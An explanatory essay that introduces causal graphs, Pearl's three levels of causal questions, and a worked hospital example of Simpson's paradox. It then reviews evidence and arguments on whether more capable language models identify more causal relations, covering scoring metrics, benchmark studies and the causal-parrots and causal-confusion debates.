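# Whether stronger language models capture more causal structure, and how to measure it

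## Causal graphs and the three kinds of causal question

Causal inference is the study of cause and effect: whether a drug cures a disease, whether a tax break raised sales, whether a patient would have lived under a different treatment. The field goes back to the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl shaped much of its present form. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define it as the science of the consequences of interventions. They add that it needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis, which describes only how things vary together. Large language models now answer causal questions too. To find out whether stronger models answer them better, researchers need to define exactly what a causal relation is and what kinds of question one can ask about it.

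A small invented example shows most of the ideas. A hospital treats 1,000 patients for the same disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors tend to give a drug to the patients who look worst, so 80% of the severe patients take it and only 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Among mild patients, 90% recover with it and 70% without it.

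| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The drug looks slightly harmful in the bottom row, where 58% of takers recover, compared with 62% of non-takers. Yet in each of the two rows above, the recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher for takers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because most takers were severe cases to begin with, but readers can't tell which comparison to trust from the table alone, without a view about what causes what.

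### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of such a view. Its points are variables, meaning anything that can take different values, and an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the hospital's graph, arrows run from severity to drug, from severity to recovery, and from drug to recovery. A causal graph must have no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

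Here, severity affects recovery directly, because severe patients do worse whatever they take, and indirectly, because it changes who gets the drug and the drug changes who recovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) treats directness as relative to the set of variables in the graph. Suppose the drug works entirely by lowering the amount of virus in the blood. Adding "amount of virus" to the graph replaces the arrow from drug to recovery with two arrows, one from drug to amount of virus and one from amount of virus to recovery, although the drug works as before. A list of direct causes is therefore right or wrong only for a particular set of variables.

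Missing arrows in a causal graph matter as much as the ones drawn. The hospital's graph has no arrow from drug to severity, which is a claim that the drug does not change how severe a case was when the patient came in. The graph also shows no hidden factor, such as age, that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, which is a claim that no such factor exists.

Two patterns of arrows cause most errors in causal analysis in practice. One is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even where neither affects the other. Severity is a confounder of drug and recovery, which is why the bottom row of the table is misleading. The remedy is to compare patients only with others of the same severity.

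A collider is the opposite pattern, a variable at which two arrows meet. Recovery is a collider because severity and the drug both point into it. Holding a collider fixed can create an association between causes that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose the hospital assigned the drug by coin toss. Half of the takers and half of the non-takers would then be severe cases, so the drug and severity would be unrelated. But among the patients who recovered, 36% of the takers and only 30% of the non-takers would be severe cases, because severe patients who recover are more likely to have taken the drug. "Control for everything you can measure" is therefore bad advice, and an analyst needs the graph to know which variables to hold fixed.

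### Structural causal models

A causal graph shows the causes of each variable but not the size or form of their effects. A structural causal model also specifies how the causes produce their effects. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model as having four parts: background variables determined outside the model, the variables of interest, a function that computes each variable of interest from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

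In the hospital example, the background variables stand for everything left to chance. A patient's case is severe or mild by luck. Whether the patient gets the drug depends on severity and on the habits of the doctor on duty. Recovery depends on severity, the drug and the patient's constitution, which nobody observes. Each equation works only from causes to effect, so forcing a patient to take the drug may change recovery but not the severity of the case on arrival.

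### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. He matches these with seeing, doing and imagining.

Association concerns which things tend to occur together, such as how likely recovery is given that a patient took the drug. This probability is written P(recovery | drug), and the table gives it directly as 58%.

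Questions at the level of intervention are about the effects of an action, such as how many patients would recover if the hospital gave the drug to everyone. Pearl writes this as P(recovery | do(drug)), where "do" marks an action from outside rather than an observation. In the structural causal model, the action replaces the equation for the drug with a constant, so that every patient takes it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrow from severity to drug, because the doctors' preference for treating severe cases no longer determines who gets the drug.

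The answer follows in one line. If everyone takes the drug, half of the takers are severe and half are mild, so recovery is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If nobody takes it, recovery is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%. The drug raises recovery by 20 points, though its takers recover less often than other patients. All the difference lies in the weights. The observed 58% is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, with the mix of patients that the doctors happened to select, while the 70% uses the mix in the whole hospital. The general rule, with z for the values of the confounder, is

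P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z).

Confounding can make a drug look better than it is, as well as worse. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If everyone were made to take the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were allowed to take it. In the model, the drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and physicians give it mostly to the resistant people.

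The formula gives the right answer only if the graph is correct. Suppose "severe" in the hospital's table described the patients' state a week after treatment began, and the drug itself had made many cases severe. Every number could stay the same, but the arrow would now run from drug to severity. Severity would be part of how the drug acts, so the plain comparison of takers with non-takers would be the right one, and the drug would lower recovery from 62% to 58%. The same table supports opposite advice under the two graphs. Pearl uses a graph of the same shape as the hospital's, with gender in place of severity, and points out that observational data on the three variables cannot test it, because an arrow joins every pair. Choosing the arrows requires other knowledge, such as how doctors prescribe.

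Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. Of all patients, 29% took the drug and recovered, and 21% took it and did not. Nobody knows how the other half would have responded to it, so recovery under universal treatment could be anything from 29% to 79%. By the same reasoning, recovery with no treatment could be anything from 31% to 81%. These ranges overlap, so they do not show whether the drug helps. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) proves that limits of this kind are the tightest that such data allow without further assumptions.

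An experiment avoids this problem by removing the arrow from severity to taking the drug. When a coin toss decides who takes the drug, severity no longer affects the choice. In a large enough trial at this hospital, about 70% of takers and 50% of non-takers would recover, whether or not anyone measured severity.

### One patient who did not recover

Counterfactual questions, the third level, are about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is whether a particular patient with a severe case, who took the drug and did not recover, would have recovered without it.

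The 30% recovery rate describes severe patients in general who go without the drug. This patient has already failed to recover with the drug, which is evidence about the patient's constitution, so the chance that this patient would have recovered without it may not be 30%. A trial cannot settle the question because nobody can test the same patient twice, with and without treatment, as Pearl (2013) observes in *Structural counterfactuals*.

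The percentages so far don't show how the drug acts on individuals, because two quite different accounts fit all of them. Each column below describes 100 severe patients.

| How the patient responds | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 30 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 20 | 50 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers in neither case | 50 | 20 |

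In both models, 50 of the 100 recover with the drug and 30 without it, so no trial could tell the models apart. They also have the same graph and differ only in the equation for recovery. In that equation, each patient has a constitution score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. In both models, a severe patient who takes the drug recovers if the score is below 50. Without the drug, the patient recovers if the score is below 30 in the first model and if it is above 70 in the second.

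Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. The first, abduction, uses the facts of the case to update what we believe about the background variables. This patient took the drug and did not recover, so the score must be 50 or more. The second step, action, replaces the equation for the drug with "not taken". The third, prediction, uses the altered model to calculate the probability of recovery. Under the first model, nobody with a score of 50 or more recovers without the drug, so the answer is 0%. Under the second model, everyone with a score above 70 recovers without it. Those scores cover 30 of the 50 points still possible, so the answer is 60%.

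Pearl describes the civil standard of responsibility as a counterfactual test, under which a defendant is responsible if, without the defendant's action, the injury would more likely than not have been avoided. In court, on identical evidence, the patient would win against whoever gave the drug under the second model and lose under the first.

Probabilities can still limit the answer at this level. With no confounding among the severe patients, the formulas of Tian and Pearl put it between 0% and 60%, and the two models give the ends of that range. If one also assumes that the drug never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it, an assumption they call monotonicity, the answer is exactly 0%. Monotonicity may be reasonable for a given drug, but justifying it requires knowledge of how the drug works, since the second model violates it and predicts the same trial results.

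Bareinboim and colleagues construct an even starker case, in which two models agree on every observation and every experiment but disagree about whether a treated patient who died would have survived untreated. In one model the patient would certainly have survived, and in the other the patient would certainly have died anyway. They prove that for almost every structural causal model, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. One exception is a drug that patients always recover with and never recover without, where experiments would settle the counterfactuals as well. Going down the levels is easier, because a full structural causal model answers all three kinds of question. Some writers doubt the scheme itself, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about whether counterfactual statements are meaningful.

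### Language models and written reasoning

People can ask a language model questions at all three levels in plain text, with or without a table like the hospital's. Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and a training algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, calls the result "a predictor, not an assistant". Given a quiz question, it may well continue with more quiz questions, because quizzes in its training data tend to continue that way.

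Post-training makes the predictor more useful. Developers show it examples of good answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may follow human preferences. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, a program can check the result instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models larger.

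Much of that extra computation goes into written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. For the hospital question, a model might write 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% before answering 70%. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how developers trained a Chinese model of the same name. They first trained it to imitate a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They followed this with another round of imitation, which included tasks other than reasoning, and a second round of reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program sets the reward by checking only the final answer, not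 the intermediate steps.

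## The claim that stronger models identify more causal relations, and what would count as showing it

The claim is that models with greater general capability identify a larger share of the true causal relations among a given set of variables in a domain, such as the treatment of one disease. To identify a relation, a model has to assert it when asked, either by answering a yes-or-no question or by listing arrows from cause to effect.

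The claim that stronger models identify more causal relations is different from three similar claims. The first is that they score higher on causal tests, but a score can rise for reasons unrelated to causation, such as the answers being in the training data. The second is that they assert fewer false relations, which a model can achieve by becoming more cautious, without identifying any new causal relations. The third is that they use causal models when they reason. Identifying relations doesn't guarantee this, since a medical student could recite every arrow in the hospital's graph and still answer from the bottom row of the table, where the drug looks harmful.

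### Scoring a graph

Suppose the hospital extends its graph to six variables: age, severity on arrival, the drug, the amount of virus after treatment, recovery and length of stay. The true graph has ten arrows. Age affects severity, the choice of drug and recovery. Severity affects the choice of drug, the amount of virus, recovery and length of stay. The drug affects the amount of virus, which affects recovery, which affects length of stay.

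A weak model outputs four causal arrows, all correct, while a strong model outputs fourteen, seven of them correct. Five of the strong model's wrong arrows, such as the one from drug to recovery, represent real effects that act through another variable. The other two, from drug to severity and from length of stay to recovery, point in the wrong direction.

Recall is the fraction of the true arrows that the model's graph includes, which is the same as the share. Precision is the fraction of the arrows in the model's graph that are true. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Structural Hamming distance is the number of corrections needed to turn the model's graph into the true one, so lower is better. Each correction adds a missing arrow, deletes an extra one or flips a reversed one. The last column of the table describes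 a model that answers yes to all 30 questions of the form "does A directly cause B?"

| | Weak model | Strong model | Yes to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows asserted | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| Correct arrows | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Recall (the share) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Structural Hamming distance | 6 | 8 | 20 |

The share nearly doubles from the weak model to the strong one, but F1 barely changes and the distance gets worse. The last column has a perfect share and contains no medical knowledge. A rise in recall therefore supports the claim only if something rules out a greater tendency to answer yes. This is a real concern because *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) found that models with higher recall often had lower precision, and in *CLEAR-3K* (2025) larger models accepted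 more valid causal explanations but also more invalid ones.

Better evidence would be recall and precision rising together. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models about every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. Averaged over the six graphs, recall was 0.53 for the small models (4 to 14 billion parameters) and 0.59 for the large ones (31 to 72 billion). Precision rose from 0.17 to 0.23. Answering yes more often would not normally raise both, so this is evidence for the claim, though the effect is small. One of the graphs has only seven variables, and several models could partly reproduce it from memory. Without that graph, recall is 0.50 for the small models and 0.54 for the large ones. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, recall barely differed between the two groups and precision was 0.018 for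 both, so more than 98% of the arrows the models asserted were absent from the published graph.

Structural Hamming distance can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, gave ten models the text of academic papers and had them reconstruct each paper's causal diagram. Recall rose from 0.111 for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, to 0.309 for GPT 5.2. Yet Llama had the best distance of the ten once the researchers divided by the number of possible arrows. The diagrams have about 37 arrows on average, so a model that returned no arrows would have had an average distance of about 37, better than the best model's 47. On sparse graphs this measure rewards returning few or no arrows, so it is a poor test of whether stronger models identify more causal relations.

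Saklad and colleagues also ran a version with the variable names supplied. Recall was 0.409 for Llama and 0.536 for Claude Opus 4.5, while precision was 0.218 for Llama and 0.582 for Opus. The stronger model's advantage came mostly from asserting fewer false arrows, and much less from finding more true ones.

### Which model is the stronger one

Researchers rank models in several ways, and the rankings differ. Parameter count, the number of adjustable weights, is the simplest measure, but companies often keep it secret. Saklad and colleagues could not give a parameter count for four of their ten models. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic spent on training, also reflects how much data a model learned from. But it does not account for improvements in method, and developers of leading models rarely publish it. Release dates are public, but developers often release a cheap model after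 a strong one.

An index that combines many benchmarks is meant to measure strength directly. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The drawback of combining so many tests, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), is that a point on the index corresponds to nothing outside it. The order of the models seems fairly reliable, though. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's.

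The index often ranks models differently than the simpler measures do. Gemma 4 31B scores 142, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with thirteen times as many parameters, scores 129. GPT-5.5 Instant came out after GPT-5.5 but scores 15 points lower. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B of equal size on the same day in July 2025. The version trained for long written reasoning scores 145, and the other scores 139.

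These disagreements can make a trend appear or disappear. The table below shows Epoch's scores beside the recall that Kumar and colleagues measured for three models on four of their graphs. They used two question formats, a yes-or-no question about each possible arrow and a three-way choice between A causing B, B causing A, and no direct relation.

| Model | Parameters | Epoch index | Recall, yes-or-no | Recall, three-way |
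|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 131 | 0.416 | 0.627 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 142 | 0.816 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 127 | 0.076 | 0.795 |

With yes-or-no questions, recall shows no trend with parameter count, but it rises with the Epoch index, from 0.076 to 0.416 to 0.816, as the claim predicts. With three-way questions, the model lowest on the index has the highest recall. Three models are too few to settle anything about language models in general, but Llama's results (bottom row) show how much recall can depend on the question format. With the same weights, and so the same knowledge of these domains, Llama had a recall of 0.076 on yes-or-no questions and 0.795 on three-way questions. The higher recall came with a worse graph overall.

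*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) sorted models into size groups from 0.35 billion to 1.7 trillion parameters and found no consistent rise in causal accuracy across them. The link with size was clearer among models from a single developer, a comparison that removes some of the other differences between models. Even within one developer's models, the effect of size depends on the task. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024), larger versions of Llama 2 were better at working out from counterfactual statements that a causal relation was absent, but size made no significant difference when the models had to infer relations from the order of events in time.

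One drawback of using an index of general strength is that causal tests also require reading, knowledge and arithmetic. Scores on them would probably rise with the index even if nothing specifically causal had improved.

### Who holds the claim, and in what form

Few authors state outright that stronger models identify more causal relations. Saklad and colleagues report instead that larger models tend to get higher test scores, and *CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that test scores correlate with parameter count among models of the GPT-4 period.

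The claim appears informally in *quick thoughts on language models*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the time of GPT-4. The post proposes a spectrum of "amount of causal structure learned", with a system that models the causal structure of the whole world at the most capable end. It argues that internet text records a great deal about how things work, from dropped objects to general relativity, and that predicting such text well means modelling what produced it. The author was unsure where existing models stood but guessed that they had learned rather little, partly because GPT-4 kept losing at tic-tac-toe even though it could discuss the game's strategy. That evidence is now old. The post also describes only a possible endpoint and does not claim that models will progress steadily towards it.

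*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a much more exact version of the claim. An agent's regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. If an agent's regret stays low after a wide range of interventions on its environment, such as forcing one variable to a fixed value or adding noise to another, an outsider could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The outsider would vary the mixture of interventions and record where the best decision switches. Those switching points determine the probabilities in the model and the arrows of its graph.

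With zero regret, the reconstructed graph is exact in almost all environments. With a little regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the graph may lack arrows for weak effects. Lower regret therefore guarantees more of the arrows, starting with the strong ones, which is close to the claim about shares. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of variables that includes all common causes, and it covers only variables that affect the agent's payoff. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the payoff by changing the environment. The main condition is that the agent makes near-optimal decisions under all of these interventions, and a high benchmark score does not show that a language model does this. The theorem also does not imply that a model would state the arrows correctly if asked.

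Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents whose actions do change the environment. What they recover is the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state. If an agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

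√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the limit on the model's error is 0.10 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201, so an agent needs a more accurate model to be competent at longer tasks. But a table of these probabilities describes the results of the agent's own actions, and may not show which features of the environment cause which others.

### The argument in four premises

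Since no theorem covers language models directly, the case for the claim has to rest on tests. An argument from tests to real causal understanding needs four premises:

1. There is a determinate set of causal relations to mark models against.
2. Stronger models recover more of that set.
3. Their test scores rise because they recover more of it.
4. The relations they recover guide their answers about interventions and counterfactuals.

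The claim that stronger models identify more causal relations is the premise about recovery. Inferring recovery from a benchmark requires the premise about scores, which fails if memorised graphs, a tendency to answer yes, or general capability explains the gains.

The share could rise even if the last premise were false, but the rise would then matter much less. Recall weights every arrow equally, but some arrows matter far more than others. In the hospital's original three-variable graph, a model that reversed only the arrow between severity and drug would get two of the three arrows right and still give the wrong advice. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use structural intervention distance, which scores a graph by the errors it would cause in predicting the effects of interventions.

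### Is there a fixed set of relations to find?

The discussion so far has assumed a correct graph, but whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Without "amount of virus", the strong model's arrow from drug to recovery would be correct. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) points out that if A causes B and B causes C, it is unclear whether a test should accept "yes" or "no" as the answer to "Does A cause C?"

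The scores change a lot if the hospital's examiner also accepts indirect causes, even though both models' answers stay the same. All 15 pairs of variables then have a true relation. The weak model's share falls from 0.40 to 0.27 (4 of 15), while the strong model's rises from 0.70 to 0.80 (12 of 15) and its precision rises from 0.50 to 0.86. Structural Hamming distance favoured the weak model before (6 against 8) and now favours the strong one (3 against 11).

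Real models do mistake indirect effects for direct ones. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, they asserted a direct arrow for 40% of the pairs with only an indirect effect, compared with 28% of the pairs with neither an indirect effect nor a reversed arrow. But the second group is so much larger that it produced roughly nine in ten of the false arrows, though most of those came from a single graph with 186 variables. Disagreement over whether an effect is direct therefore accounts for only a small share of the false arrows.

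The wording of a variable can also affect a model's answer. A standard test graph about lung disease has a variable called "Asia", which Zhou and colleagues note stands for a visit to Asia. A model that interprets it as the continent may reasonably report no link with disease. Even when the wording is clear, the answer can depend on circumstances. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) gives the example of rain, which causes flooding in a monsoon where drainage is poor but not in a drizzle where it is good. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) separates general relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from particular ones, such as smoking having caused one patient's cancer, and a count that mixes the two has no clear meaning.

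Scores also depend on the experts who draw the graphs. Saklad and colleagues told each model how many variables to use because "there are many valid levels of abstraction for each graph". Between 85% and 90% of the arrows that models proposed had some support in the source paper's text, but only 17% to 33% matched the diagram its authors had drawn. About 90% of those diagrams also contain feedback loops, so they are not causal graphs in the strict sense. A second annotator recopied 37 of the diagrams and agreed almost perfectly with the first, which shows that the copying was accurate, but not that a second expert on the subject would have drawn the same diagram. Kumar and colleagues also had no alternative versions of their six graphs to compare. Some answer keys are wrong. Yang and colleagues found one that explains why a man called to comfort his girlfriend, who had sent him a crying emoticon,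 by defining emoticons.

Once someone has fixed the variables, the circumstances and whether indirect causes count, it is a factual question whether an arrow belongs in the graph. In principle, an experiment could answer it by changing one variable, holding the others fixed and watching for an effect. But there is no total number of causal relations in the world, so there is no way to calculate what share of them a model identifies. The defensible claim is that stronger models identify more of the relations for a fixed list of variables and a fixed rule for marking.

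Comparisons between models can also be valid with an imperfect answer key, provided its faults don't favour stronger or weaker models, but sometimes they will. A model that proposes many sensible indirect links loses marks under a strict key, and a model that was trained on the source paper gains marks by repeating the choices made in it. Researchers can check for the first problem by marking the same answers under both the strict and the generous rule. To avoid both problems, they can invent the system themselves, as Richens and Everitt did when they generated 1,000 random environments to test their theorem. The key is then exact, but a high score is no longer evidence of medical knowledge.

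## Whether training on text can yield causal knowledge

In pre-training, a language model learns from what people have written and can't intervene in the events they describe, for example by giving a patient a drug and observing the result. If text lacks the information needed to tell causes from mere associations, training larger models on more of it will not raise the share of causal relations they identify.

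### The limits of observation

The main theoretical reason to doubt that training on text can yield causal knowledge is the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that complete information at one of Pearl's levels almost always leaves questions at the next level open.

The theorem compares the true structural causal model of a system with every other model that has the same variables. Some of these alternatives match the true model on association, meaning that they give every combination of observed values the same probability. If all of these also matched it on interventions, the level of intervention would "collapse" to the level of association, and observation alone would determine the effect of every action. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the true models for which this happens have measure zero, so a model picked at random has zero probability of being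 one of them. For nearly every system, then, some alternative model fits all the observations but predicts the effects of actions incorrectly.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that "no amount of time or space for computation" gets around this limit, and neither does any amount of data. Records from a million more patients would help estimate the hospital's 58% recovery rate more precisely, but they wouldn't show which of the rival models is right, because the models all predict that same rate.

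Still, the theorem applies only to someone who has the observations and nothing else, and it leaves some questions open, not necessarily all. Anything that rules out rival causal models can help settle them, which may include a causal graph from an expert or an assumption about the form of the equations. For example, one standard method assumes linear effects and random variation that is not normally distributed. Given measurements from many cities, it can infer that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Richens and Everitt point out that neural networks have many built-in biases. These help only if they happen to favour the true model.

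### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) start from the same theorem and observe that it seems to refute the idea that scale is enough. They then describe a "loop hole", which is that the causal assumptions the theorem requires might themselves appear in the training data. For example, a reader of a Wikipedia article explaining that air gets colder with altitude can learn the causal relation without having to infer it from a table of altitudes and temperatures.

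To make this exact, they define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables contain causal facts about another model. Their example starts from a real correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, a coin toss makes each country rich or poor. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second toss comes up heads, and has many laureates if a third does. Poor countries eat little chocolate and have few laureates.

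A quarter of all countries then have many laureates. The proportion is half among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, because all of them are rich, and a sixth among the rest. Forcing every country to eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall proportion at a quarter, because chocolate does not appear in the equation for laureates. But someone who had only these figures might conclude that eating a lot of chocolate triples a country's chances of having many laureates.

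A second model can have a single variable whose value is the causal graph of the first. Zečević and colleagues write this graph as a grid of zeros and ones, with a one for each arrow. The grid has ones for the arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, and a zero for chocolate to laureates. Forcing chocolate on a country therefore leaves the rate for laureates at its ordinary value of a quarter. Reading the grid is observation, the lowest of Pearl's levels, yet it answers this question about intervention in the first model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the causal knowledge was already in the grid.

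Encyclopedias and textbooks state many causal relations in sentences. Suppose a training set has 100 passages explaining why countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, and 90 attribute the correlation to wealth and 10 to chocolate. A model trained to predict this text will learn to give wealth as the explanation about nine times in ten, so its most likely answer will be right even though the training set contains no figures for any country. If the proportions were reversed, its most likely answer would be wrong but equally fluent.

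Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. To prove this, one would have to identify the meta models behind the training text, show that the causal facts were the best answers by the training measure, and show that language models do give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult", and they tested only whether models answer correctly.

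Some of Zečević and colleagues' own results fit the conjecture badly. In one test, they gave models short causal chains made of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asked whether one caused another. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. The researchers warned that two of their other question sets might have leaked into GPT-4's training data, but gave no such warning about this one. Encyclopedias don't describe what these invented things cause, but the question gave GPT-4 the links, and it may have learned from other texts how such chains work. The result is therefore weak evidence about where causal knowledge comes from, but it rules out a strict reading of the conjecture, in which the model must have seen each fact before.

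The parrot argument is also compatible with larger models identifying a larger share of causal relations. A larger model retains more of what it reads, so it should be able to recite more of the relations that people have written down, and reciting a true relation counts as identifying it. Memorisation tests can show how much of the measured share comes from recitation. If the argument is right, the share cannot grow beyond the written relations, and the model cannot use the relations it recites. Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning from measurements amounts to understanding, while reading about the results does not. That standard would also exclude most of what medical students know about drugs, because they learn it by reading.

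### Text as a record of experiments

Much of what people write describes what happened when someone intervened. A report of the hospital's coin-toss trial would include the result that 70% of the patients assigned to the drug recovered, compared with 50% of the others. This is information at the level of intervention, so a model can learn it from text without drawing a causal conclusion from observations, and the hierarchy theorem doesn't rule that out. But people have run trials on only some questions, and some published results are wrong.

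A model could go beyond the causal results stated in its training text by learning how to investigate. An agent can provably learn, from passive data alone, a general strategy for exploiting certain causal structures, provided it can intervene at test time. Suppose the data record an engineer who turns one dial at a time on a series of machines, notes which gauges move, and then uses the dial that matters most. An agent that imitates this procedure can apply it to a machine whose wiring appears in no record, because its own interventions supply the missing information. In experiments, agents trained to imitate an expert on a simple task of this kind learned to generalise. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* also cites work in which language models trained from scratch on passive data learned strategies that worked on causal structures they had not seen.

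Internet text contains many examples of people investigating things, so training on it at a larger scale could also teach a model a strategy for experimenting. That strategy could raise the share of causal structure the model captures, but only in tests where the model can act. It wouldn't help a model that only answers a list of yes-or-no questions about a disease.

There is also evidence that prediction alone can give a network an internal model of whatever produces its data. Richens and Everitt describe a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board encoded in the network's internal activity. When they altered the encoding, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. Researchers have since decoded an implied causal model from the activity of a network trained on strings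 that describe noisy interventions in structural causal models. When they edited the decoded model, the output changed as expected. The network could also answer counterfactual questions about models for which it was trained only on interventional data. Both networks learned from small, consistent worlds. It is much harder to say whether training on prediction produces such internal models from internet text, where descriptions conflict and most variables go unmentioned.

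### Causal confusion as an argument against scaling

The Alignment Forum post *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* argues that more data of the same kind will not stop a model from mistaking correlation for causation. In its example, a person wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out. A model trained on data about the clothes and purchases, but not the weather, may treat wearing shorts as a cause of buying ice cream.

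In the post's numbers, the person in shorts buys ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days. What a model should predict on seeing shorts therefore depends on how often sun accompanies them. In a place where 80% of shorts days are sunny, the right figure is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%. In a place where only 20% are sunny, it is 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both places will predict about 58% and be wrong in each. More data shifts the average without fixing the fault. Only a record of the weather, or a label saying where each example came from, would do that. (The post weights the two rates by how common sun is overall, which is the right formula for an intervention and the wrong one for a prediction. Its argument survives the correction.)

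The second half of the argument is that developers train models on static text and then let them act. In the hospital's records, a note that a doctor gave the drug is evidence that the case was severe, but a model's own decision to give the drug is not evidence about the patient. A model that treats its own words as a doctor's will infer a severe case and expect 58% of such patients to recover, when the true figure is 70%. The post cites earlier work on "delusions" of this kind, in which a language model mistakes its own error for an expert's statement and builds on it. A comment published with *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* likewise objects that developers are scaling up the prediction of a static dataset, when models need to predict the consequences of their actions.

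One commenter objected that causation comes up constantly in the training text, both in general terms (correlation is not causation) and in particular cases (the moon causes tides), and that people learn most of their science from books and papers rather than from running their own trials. Another argued that a deep network can infer a hidden common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream even if nobody names it. The reply was that without labels or interventions, the network can't identify the right hidden variables. A third commenter appealed to compression, arguing that a model under pressure to predict more and more text should eventually drop a shallow pattern like "shorts cause ice cream" in favour of the sun as the cause, because the sun explains much more.

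The commenters seem to be right about shorts and ice cream, because people often write about the weather and a model trained on text can learn from that. The argument still holds where nobody recorded the confounder, as when the hospital fails to write down severity. The point about compression is weaker, because a model doesn't have to choose between the causal account and the misleading correlation. As another commenter suggested, it could learn both, since each is useful for predicting some text. Which one it uses would then depend on the prompt.

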